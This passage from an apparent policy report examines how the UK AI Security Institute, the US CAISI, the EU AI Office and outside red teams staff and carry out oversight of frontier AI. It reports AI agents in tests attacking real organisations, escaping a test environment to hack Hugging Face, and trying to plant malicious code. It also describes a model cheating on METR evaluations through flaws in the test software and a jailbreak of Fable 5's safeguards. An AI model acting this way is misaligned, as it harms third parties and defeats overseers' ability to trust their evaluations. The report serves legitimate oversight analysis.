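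The tests also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's abilities in this area were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and an OpenAI model then exceeded the new trend. An overseer therefore needs people who can keep replacing its tests.

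Findings that developers don't welcome are stronger evidence of the institute's independence. The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's and Google's. According to its list of publications, in September 2026 it published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The institute published this even though it depends on OpenAI for access.

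Finding gaps in safeguards does not seem to require experience at a developer, though. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team that attacks safeguards, was 25 in May 2026 and had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard. Academics in Italy have also got past one model's safeguards. Experience at a developer probably helps more with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Irving wrote in 2024 that he spent most of his time on them.

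The institute's worst failure came in late July 2026, when AI agents in one of its routine cybersecurity tests used their internet connection to target real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs, 17 of them by a single Anthropic model. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a piece of public software, but the volunteer who maintained it noticed the code and rejected it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

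The institute's staff had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see the most the models could do. They had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough. Nobody was monitoring the test with tools designed for that purpose, and some of the instructions mistakenly told agents that the task had no legitimate solution. The agents began misbehaving on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff then stopped the tests within about an hour.

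The institute disclosed all this itself, promised tighter controls and planned to have METR review the incident. It also said that its set-up was common practice among people who test frontier models. That partly excuses the institute, but it also warns that a body recruiting from AI developers may inherit their habits, as the NRC inherited the nuclear industry's assumptions about accidents. Nobody has shown that inherited habits caused the institute's mistake, and evaluators with no industry experience might have made it too.

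### Access without legal power

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British institute with the Japanese and American ones that followed it. All three were technical government bodies focused on advanced AI, and safety testing was central to their work. None had regulatory powers. The British institute was far better funded than the American one, which had $10 million. Critics already worried that the institutes' relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

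The British institute still depends on the developers' goodwill. A company that dislikes its findings can stop sharing models, and the institute could do little except complain. The companies also decide how much it sees, and the Star reports that its researchers get no information about how the leading models are trained. The institute, however, says it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. Both accounts could be accurate if the companies explain some of their safety methods but withhold their training records. In that case, the institute employs people who know what a normal training log looks like but cannot see the companies' logs.

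The institute also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. It has good reason to hide instructions for making a weapon, but secrecy also makes it hard for the public to tell whether the institute has played down a weakness to protect a relationship. It is more open than INPO, because it publishes some bad results and names the models.

Research agreements bring the institute even closer to the developers. It signed an expanded agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. It has also worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. Joint projects can teach its staff things that testing alone would not, including how the developers' internal monitoring works. But they also give staff a reason to avoid annoying a partner. The institute could limit this conflict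 of interest by having one group run the joint projects and another evaluate the partner's models.

In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth defended the voluntary approach by arguing that early or overly broad regulation of such a fast-moving technology could damage innovation, and that policymakers first needed people able to measure the risks. This was a strong argument in 2023, because a law passed that summer would have given inspection powers to a department with one frontier AI researcher. The FAA shows the danger of having legal power without enough people who can use it. Voluntary access let the institute learn by testing real models, and a future regulator could take over its staff and methods.

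The argument has weakened as the institute has grown. The institute now has the experts, but in September 2026 it lost some of its access to models for reasons unrelated to their skill. The White House asked the developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that the institute can no longer count on early access and should do more than test models before release, such as helping to build up private testing firms.

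A law would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain, which would stop a developer from refusing because it disliked a report. But Parliament could not stop the American government from holding back a model made in the United States. A law that applied only to models on the British market would also have missed the institute's best-known evaluation, of Mythos Preview, which was not on public sale when the institute tested it.

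## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute on President Biden's instructions in November 2023, the same month that Britain's taskforce became an institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Like its British counterpart, it tests frontier models with the developers' consent and can't stop a release. It has had much less money than the British institute, and since 2025 its worst problems have come from the US government.

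### Two new names in three years

The institute reached its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. President Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The institute still had its voluntary agreements, but Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the cancellation ended a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

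In June 2025 the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But the centre went on testing models, and in May 2026 it signed new voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models for national-security risks in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

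President Trump issued an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026, the day several developers signed a voluntary safety accord with him. Agencies began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* explains on NASA's website. The centre also adopted the term in its next name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

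### What $10 million a year can buy

The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It would pay for fewer than eight employees at Anthropic's average cost, or about 23 at the American audit board's budget per head, well short of the hypothetical overseer's 36 evaluators. The actual number could be higher if the centre's researchers cost less than auditors. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the centre "tiny" and mentions departures.

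Members of both parties in Congress want to give the centre more money. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would make the centre permanent and double its budget to $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. At the audit board's cost per employee, that would pay for about 225 people, nearly as many as the British institute employs. He proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. The committee's Republicans also list an amendment he withdrew that would have let the centre hire enough technical experts for its work.

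Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Congress in July that the centre could use more money. He said the experts it needed could easily earn more in the private sector, and he hoped to attract them for "tours of duty", a phrase some recruits to the British institute also use.

A small budget also makes it harder for the centre to refuse help from the companies it tests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promises government evaluators a large amount of computing power and says the company's technical staff will work alongside them during pre-release tests. This help could improve the tests, but a centre with $10 million a year could not easily replace it if Anthropic withdrew it.

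### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the centre. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, so he had inside experience of two developers whose models the centre tested. The department replaced him within days.

At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

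News reports disagree about whether Burns had already taken up the post. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the Washington Post reported that he had been asked to resign as director and that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department picked someone else. The article had said Burns would leave the centre before it was corrected. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) repeated the corrected account in July.

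Most other accounts are closer to the Post's. The Associated Press reported that the director "was hired and then fired within days". In a letter to Lutnick, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee wrote that Burns was removed four days into his tenure (Khanna, 2026), but the letter cites the Post and so adds little independent support. Both versions could be partly right, because a new official can start work before finishing the paperwork. The difference affects how much Burns could have learned, since a director might see developers' confidential test results in his first week, while a candidate would not.

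The department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to move in a different direction. The claim that he lost the job because of Anthropic therefore comes from press reports, not an official explanation. If the Post is right that the White House noticed the connection only after choosing him, nobody can have checked his last employer against a clear standard beforehand.

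### Ethical and political objections to an insider

There was a reasonable ethical case against appointing Burns. He might have gone easy on former colleagues or stood to gain from the company's success. Under a rule like the audit board's, he would have had to stay out of decisions about Anthropic for 12 months, and also out of decisions about OpenAI if he had left it within the past five years. Both were among the five developers with testing agreements. A director who can't rule on either leaves much of the job to a deputy, so a government could reasonably prefer someone else.

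But that argument would apply equally to a recruit from Google DeepMind or xAI. A political objection depends on which company is in a dispute with the government, and it disappears if the dispute is settled. Reports of Burns's removal attribute it to his link to Anthropic, not to OpenAI, which suggests a political motive. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic was his more recent employer and so the more serious conflict of interest.

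Published conflict-of-interest rules would have made it easier to judge why Burns lost the job. If the rules had required him to sell shares or wait for a fixed period, the department could have named the condition he failed to meet. If he had met every condition, outsiders would have known that he was removed for another reason. Such conditions had already worked in Britain for Ian Hogarth, who agreed to sell his Anthropic shares when he became chair of the taskforce.

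Rules would probably not have saved Burns's job, since an administration that distrusts a director can usually find a way to replace him. They would help mainly by stopping officials from passing off a political decision as an ethical one, and by making clear to the next applicant what the government expects.

Political vetting also shrinks the pool of recruits. In the invented example, strict conflict rules left 39 recruits for 36 posts. If the government also refused the four from developer A, the overseer would be one recruit short. The loss could be larger, because people at other developers can't tell which company will be out of favour by the time they apply.

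### Chris Fall and the vacancy since July

The department gave the job to Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. His background was in government science, so he had none of Burns's ties to the developers. He resigned on 20 July 2026, after three months.

A Commerce official said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The department's April statement to Mitchell had simply called Fall the centre's "next Director". Khanna's letter refers to Fall's resignation in one passage and calls him "ousted" in another, but offers no evidence that anyone forced him out.

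Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had been sworn in as director of NIST three weeks earlier and still runs that agency. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but by 8 November, nearly four months after Fall resigned, it had not done so.

### The halt to public reports

Even before Fall left, the White House had limited what the centre could publish. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) explains that the order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers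 and researchers.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The White House later set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and the centre was not on the list of participating agencies, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

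Some work continued despite the pause. CAISI (2026) completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on 8 July and published its findings. It judged the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study of another Chinese model.

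Both reports concerned Chinese models. The administration's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to study such models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and, where appropriate, to publish the results. But Khanna cites a report that the centre's latest evaluations no longer included this material. He also asked why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

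Security is a good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but a weaker one for withholding every finding about American models while publishing summaries of what Chinese models can do, because the centre could publish similar summaries of both. Publishing only the Chinese results suits a government that wants to show American AI in the lead, though American developers may also have insisted on confidentiality when they agreed to testing.

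Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Kratsios in June to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that open results help outside researchers and warn businesses about unsafe models. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to take two of its newest models offline worldwide. The centre is part of the department, but there is no public evidence that it helped bring about the order. The centre tested the models' safeguards before the government lifted the restrictions.

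Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They were versions of the same system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon's researchers found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then called the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

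The order came the next day in a letter signed by Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its foreign employees, access to the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality quickly, so it shut the models off for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event | The centre's known part |
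|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | Government and private testers attack Fable 5's safeguards | Unclear: Anthropic refers only to "the US government" |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive calls the treasury secretary | None |
| 12 June | The commerce secretary signs the order | None |
| 12 to 30 June | Anthropic adds a filter against Amazon's technique | Tests the old and new safeguards |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Unclear: nobody has said how much its tests counted |

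S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The centre could still have had a role, because it belongs to the same department and consulting it would not count as a review by another agency. But an expert assessment would have been the obvious thing to cite in defence of the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

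Anthropic made the centre's view public on 30 June, when it wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both sets of safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well even of the safeguards in place when Lutnick signed the order. But Anthropic had an interest in quoting them favourably, and the pause on public reports made it hard for outsiders to check the quotation against the centre's own account.

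The meaning of the earlier government tests is also disputed. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to release Fable 5, and the think tank CEPA describes the model as "reviewed and cleared" before launch. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic knew someone might get past the safeguards and released the model anyway. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic had said openly that no safeguard was perfect. The centre has no legal power to clear a model, so a good result from its testers does not protect a developer if a cabinet secretary later disagrees.

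### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. Cairncross therefore already had some claim to run the centre when he helped stop its reports in June.

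The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that the White House could make the centre's work political, and that its findings could be altered or toned down to please the technology industry. Others think the centre could gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

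The British institute's history partly supports the second group, because its early closeness to the prime minister came with generous funding and promises of access to models. Kratsios has also said publicly that the American centre needs more resources. But the British institute later published unwelcome findings about named models, while the American centre came under closer White House control after White House officials stopped its reports. An informal arrangement is especially risky, because it leaves no clear record of who asked for a change to a finding.

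Political control is a different threat from capture by industry. An elected government is entitled to decide what the centre should work on and who should lead it. The harm comes when officials suppress or change technical findings for political reasons, which they may do to help a company or to punish one. The critics quoted by the Associated Press fear favours to industry, whereas the June order hurt a developer that the administration already distrusted. Industry was not pushing for a weaker centre in this case. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre the week before news of the pause on its reports.

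Cooling-off periods and share sales do not address this threat. A fixed term for the director might help, though a fixed term did not protect the nuclear commissioner whom Trump dismissed. A legal duty to publish would be harder to get around. Congress could require the centre to release a summary of every evaluation by a fixed date, and to state which agency removed any material and why. The NSA could still keep attack methods secret, but officials would have to disclose that they had withheld a result.

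## The European AI Office

The European AI Office has the legal power to demand information from developers and to have a model taken off the European market, while its British and American counterparts depend on voluntary access. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which launched it in 2024 to help enforce the AI Act. Its powers over frontier developers took effect on 2 August 2026, while it was still hiring staff to exercise them.

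### What the office can demand

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Companies that put such a model on the EU market must document it and publish a summary of the content they trained it on. If the model poses a "systemic risk", they must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations).

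The website artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, sets out what the Commission can do to enforce these duties:

- It can request documents and any other information it needs. The developer must not give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
- If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give them access.
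- It can require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withholding information or access is enough to incur a fine.

For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its tests and safeguards before evaluating a model or requiring changes. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

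Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus. The final package delayed rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, but the powers over general-purpose models still began on time, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The Commission's proposal would also have given the office more to supervise, including AI products whose maker also built the underlying model.

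### Slow hiring from a small pool

In early 2024 the Commission expected the office to need about 100 people, 20 of them transferred from elsewhere in the Commission, and planned no additional financing (Euronews, 2024). By May the target had risen to 140, with about 80 still to recruit (Kroet, 2024). By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

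It seems to have missed that goal. In 2026, before the new powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the office had "more than 140" staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people days before enforcement began. The hypothetical overseer in the first section needed that many evaluators for only six developers. On 31 July the Commission announced 38 more staff for the office, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). But in late September the New York Times counted only about 40 people in the safety unit, as *The EU AI Act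 Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes. The new staff may not have arrived by then, or may have joined other units.

Critics had asked for far more staff. In European Business Review, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for over 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone.

Pay is one obstacle to hiring. Job adverts in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year, on which EU staff pay little tax. Even the top figure is less than a tenth of Anthropic's average cost per employee. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales make it hard for the office to offer more, whereas the British institute can add a technical allowance to civil-service pay.

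The office can also hire only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though Baneth doubts that any formal quota exists. A citizenship rule can shrink the pool of candidates as much as a strict conflict-of-interest rule. Many European specialists have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Euronews (2025) reported that the office advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and was still recruiting in May 2025. That autumn the post was still vacant, and the safety unit had no head. Petropoulos and Reddel warned in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that other scientists would be reluctant to join without a well-qualified adviser. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the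 AI Office's first requests for information*, the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser.

It is unclear how many of the technical staff came from developers. The office recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds in 2024, but the published totals do not include their previous employers. Transformer names three recruits to the safety unit, of whom one came from Google, one from the British institute, and one from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. At least two people left the office for the British institute in 2025, so the two bodies are competing for some of the same staff.

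### The scientific panel

To make up for its small staff, the office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of whom work at universities. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, almost a year after it first invited applications, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

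Nationality also restricts who can join the panel, but less than it restricts the office's own staff. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the members to come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of these countries gets between one and three places if it has suitable candidates. Zenner, an adviser to Voss, doubted in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on advanced AI. He wanted the Commission to choose members for their expertise and depart from the quotas where necessary.

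Eleven of the panel's 60 members come from other countries, one below the maximum, according to the European Commission's list. They include Yoshua Bengio, who later urged safety researchers to leave the developers, and Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI. The panel therefore gives the office access to people it could not hire as staff.

The panel's main power is to issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a risk across the EU. An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, which means 31 people. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, starting when it considers the alert complete. If at least 20 members agree, the panel can also ask the office to request information from a developer. The office can refuse. If it accepts, only the member leading the task and the appointed contributors see the developer's answer.

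Members are paid for tasks the office requests but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, so busy academics have little incentive to look for problems.

The office can also appoint independent experts from outside the panel to evaluate models. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to do this as even thinner than the office's own staff. The consultancies that Schons and colleagues tested might enlarge it, though the office would still have to direct their work and check their ties to developers. (Standards for private auditors come up with the proposals for an industry-funded body.)

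### A recent insider who still holds shares

The panel's independence test mainly covers present ties. A member may not work for a company that provides AI models or systems, or have a contract with one that could affect the member's independence. To see how the test treats past ties, suppose a researcher who left a frontier developer last year and still owns €500,000 of its shares applies to join the panel. She would have to fill in the form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025).

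| Question | Her answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Do you work for an AI provider now? | No | She passes, because there is no cooling-off period |
| Do you have a contract with one? | Perhaps, if an agreement with the company covers her shares | Officials must decide whether it counts |
| Have you worked for an organisation in this field in the past five years? | Yes | She declares the job |
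| Do you own more than €10,000 of shares in one? | Yes | She declares the shares |

Neither declaration disqualifies her automatically. If officials find no conflict of interest, she joins without restrictions. If they find one, they can reject her or keep her out of certain meetings, drafting work and votes. The Commission publishes members' declarations, so outsiders could see that she owned the shares.

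The European rules do not require a researcher to sell her holdings in a developer, whereas the American audit board bans such holdings and Ian Hogarth agreed to sell his in Britain. The European rules are better for recruitment, because a researcher can join without giving up what may be most of her savings, but they leave a great deal to officials' judgement.

If an expert on the panel owns shares in her former employer, keeping her away from that company's cases would not be enough, because an alert about a rival's model might also raise the value of her shares. She would have a financial interest in almost every decision about a frontier developer, and keeping her out of all of them would leave her with little to do. The Commission would do better to require her to sell the shares as a condition of joining.

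Recusals also make alerts harder to issue, because an alert needs a majority of all members, not just of those who vote. If ten of the 60 members had to step aside, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%.

Zenner argues that some ties to industry are acceptable if enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. That is reasonable when the whole panel votes, but less reassuring when one member leads a task with two contributors, because a single conflict of interest then matters much more.

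### The first requests

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU.

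Two incidents that summer made the safety questions urgent. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)).

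In October Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of their models. The office sent the requests after it found the documents the companies had supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October.

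Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. This gap is awkward for an overseer of frontier AI because some of the most dangerous failures may happen inside the developer. Closing it would require a change in the law or a court ruling, even if the office had more experts. Reports up to early December describe requests and warnings, but no fines or recalls.

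### Can legal power replace expertise?

Legal power can reduce the number of experts an overseer needs, because the developer's experts have to do some of the work. British evaluators do not see how the leading models are trained, but European officials can demand the records, ask about unfamiliar terms, and keep asking until they understand the answers. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may know things the company left out of its official answers.

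The office can also compare companies. If it asks six developers the same question and only five describe a certain safety experiment, even an official with no inside experience can ask the sixth why its answer omits the experiment. This partly replaces the insider's knowledge of what a competent safety team would have done. But comparison won't reveal an omission that all six share, and it is harder when each developer trains its models and records the results in its own way.

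The main objection is that the power to demand an answer is of little use to an official who cannot judge it. The FAA could refuse to certify a plane, yet it did not understand MCAS from the documents Boeing gave it. Fines for misleading answers also would not help when an answer is honest and complete but rests on a bad assumption, as one of Boeing's calculations for the 737 MAX did.

Expertise also determines how much the threat of a fine is worth:

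Expected fine = chance that officials notice a misleading answer × size of the fine

Suppose the fine would be the maximum, 3% of turnover. If officials have a 1% chance of noticing the problem, the expected fine is 0.03% of turnover. If better experts raise that chance to 50%, the expected fine rises to 1.5%. Both chances are invented for illustration. A developer may also fear bad publicity, but that too depends on somebody noticing the problem.

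The October requests show that the office could tell when voluntary documents were not enough. They are weak evidence of deep expertise, though, because the companies had already disclosed the incidents and anyone could see they had more to explain. A better test will be whether the office finds a problem that no developer has announced.

Legal power is therefore a good substitute for access and a partial one for inside experience, but not a substitute for the ability to judge a safety argument. The office could use its few experts more efficiently by having them write the questions and read the most important answers, while lawyers and generalists handle deadlines, missing documents and comparisons between companies. Three panel members could do the experts' share of this work for one developer in far less time than they would need to test its model. The office would have to let them see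 the answers, but the current rules allow it to refuse.

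## Red teams and testers invited in before a release

European officials can now demand access to a frontier model, but most other outside testers see an unreleased model only if its developer invites them. Many of these testers are biologists or security specialists who have never worked for an AI company. An overseer can therefore use their work to estimate how many of its staff could come from other fields.

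### Three experiments in 2023

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited a red team of more than 50 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and international security to look for weaknesses in the model. In August, anyone attending DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, could compete to make chatbots from several developers misbehave. A month later OpenAI invited applications for its Red Teaming Network, a standing list of experts it could call on for later models. OpenAI chose the members of both the GPT-4 red team and the network.

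Organisations now do much of this work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside assessment besides red teaming. Independent groups run their own tests, reviewers check the company's methods, and subject experts try a model and record their judgements in a survey.

### What testers agree to

The developer decides whether to invite anyone. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promises outside tests of safeguards only if "we deem that a deployment warrants" them. OpenAI likes to use red teams that have worked on several of its launches, because they already know its rules and safeguards, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). This saves time, but it also gives the testers an incentive to please OpenAI so that it keeps hiring them.

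OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline the offer. Payment never depends on the result, which removes the most obvious reason to favor the company, but testers may still want to be invited back before the next release.

Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, confidential information includes everything an unreleased model produces, any work testers base on that output, and the terms of the contract. Testers may publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI approves the text in writing. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One excerpt exempts results from a version already on general release, so a tester might be able to repeat an experiment after the release and publish it freely, but that would be too late to influence the release.

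What testers can learn depends as much on the version of the model they get as on their contract. OpenAI gave testers of its o3 model both early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and the final candidates for launch, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Some testers also get a version without the usual safeguards, or can read the model's reasoning. Without such access, a tester who sees the model refuse a dangerous question cannot tell whether it could have answered.

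Outside testers often have little time before a release. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Four private red-teaming firms got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June and kept testing for more than a month, but OpenAI gave the main model to selected organisations after only 23 days. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before a launch.

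In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible when a report would help attackers. It is harder to justify when assessors find that a model is too dangerous to release, because the company could release the model before the report comes out.

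### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, the day the first organisations received the model. OpenAI had given METR the final version and a "railfree" version, which lacks the usual trained refusals. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex software for tests and updated its answers to METR's questions about risk. In the report, METR doesn't say how long it had access or mention any payment.

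METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by exploiting flaws in the test software to find hidden answers. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

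| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's independent judgement relied partly on evidence from the model's developer.

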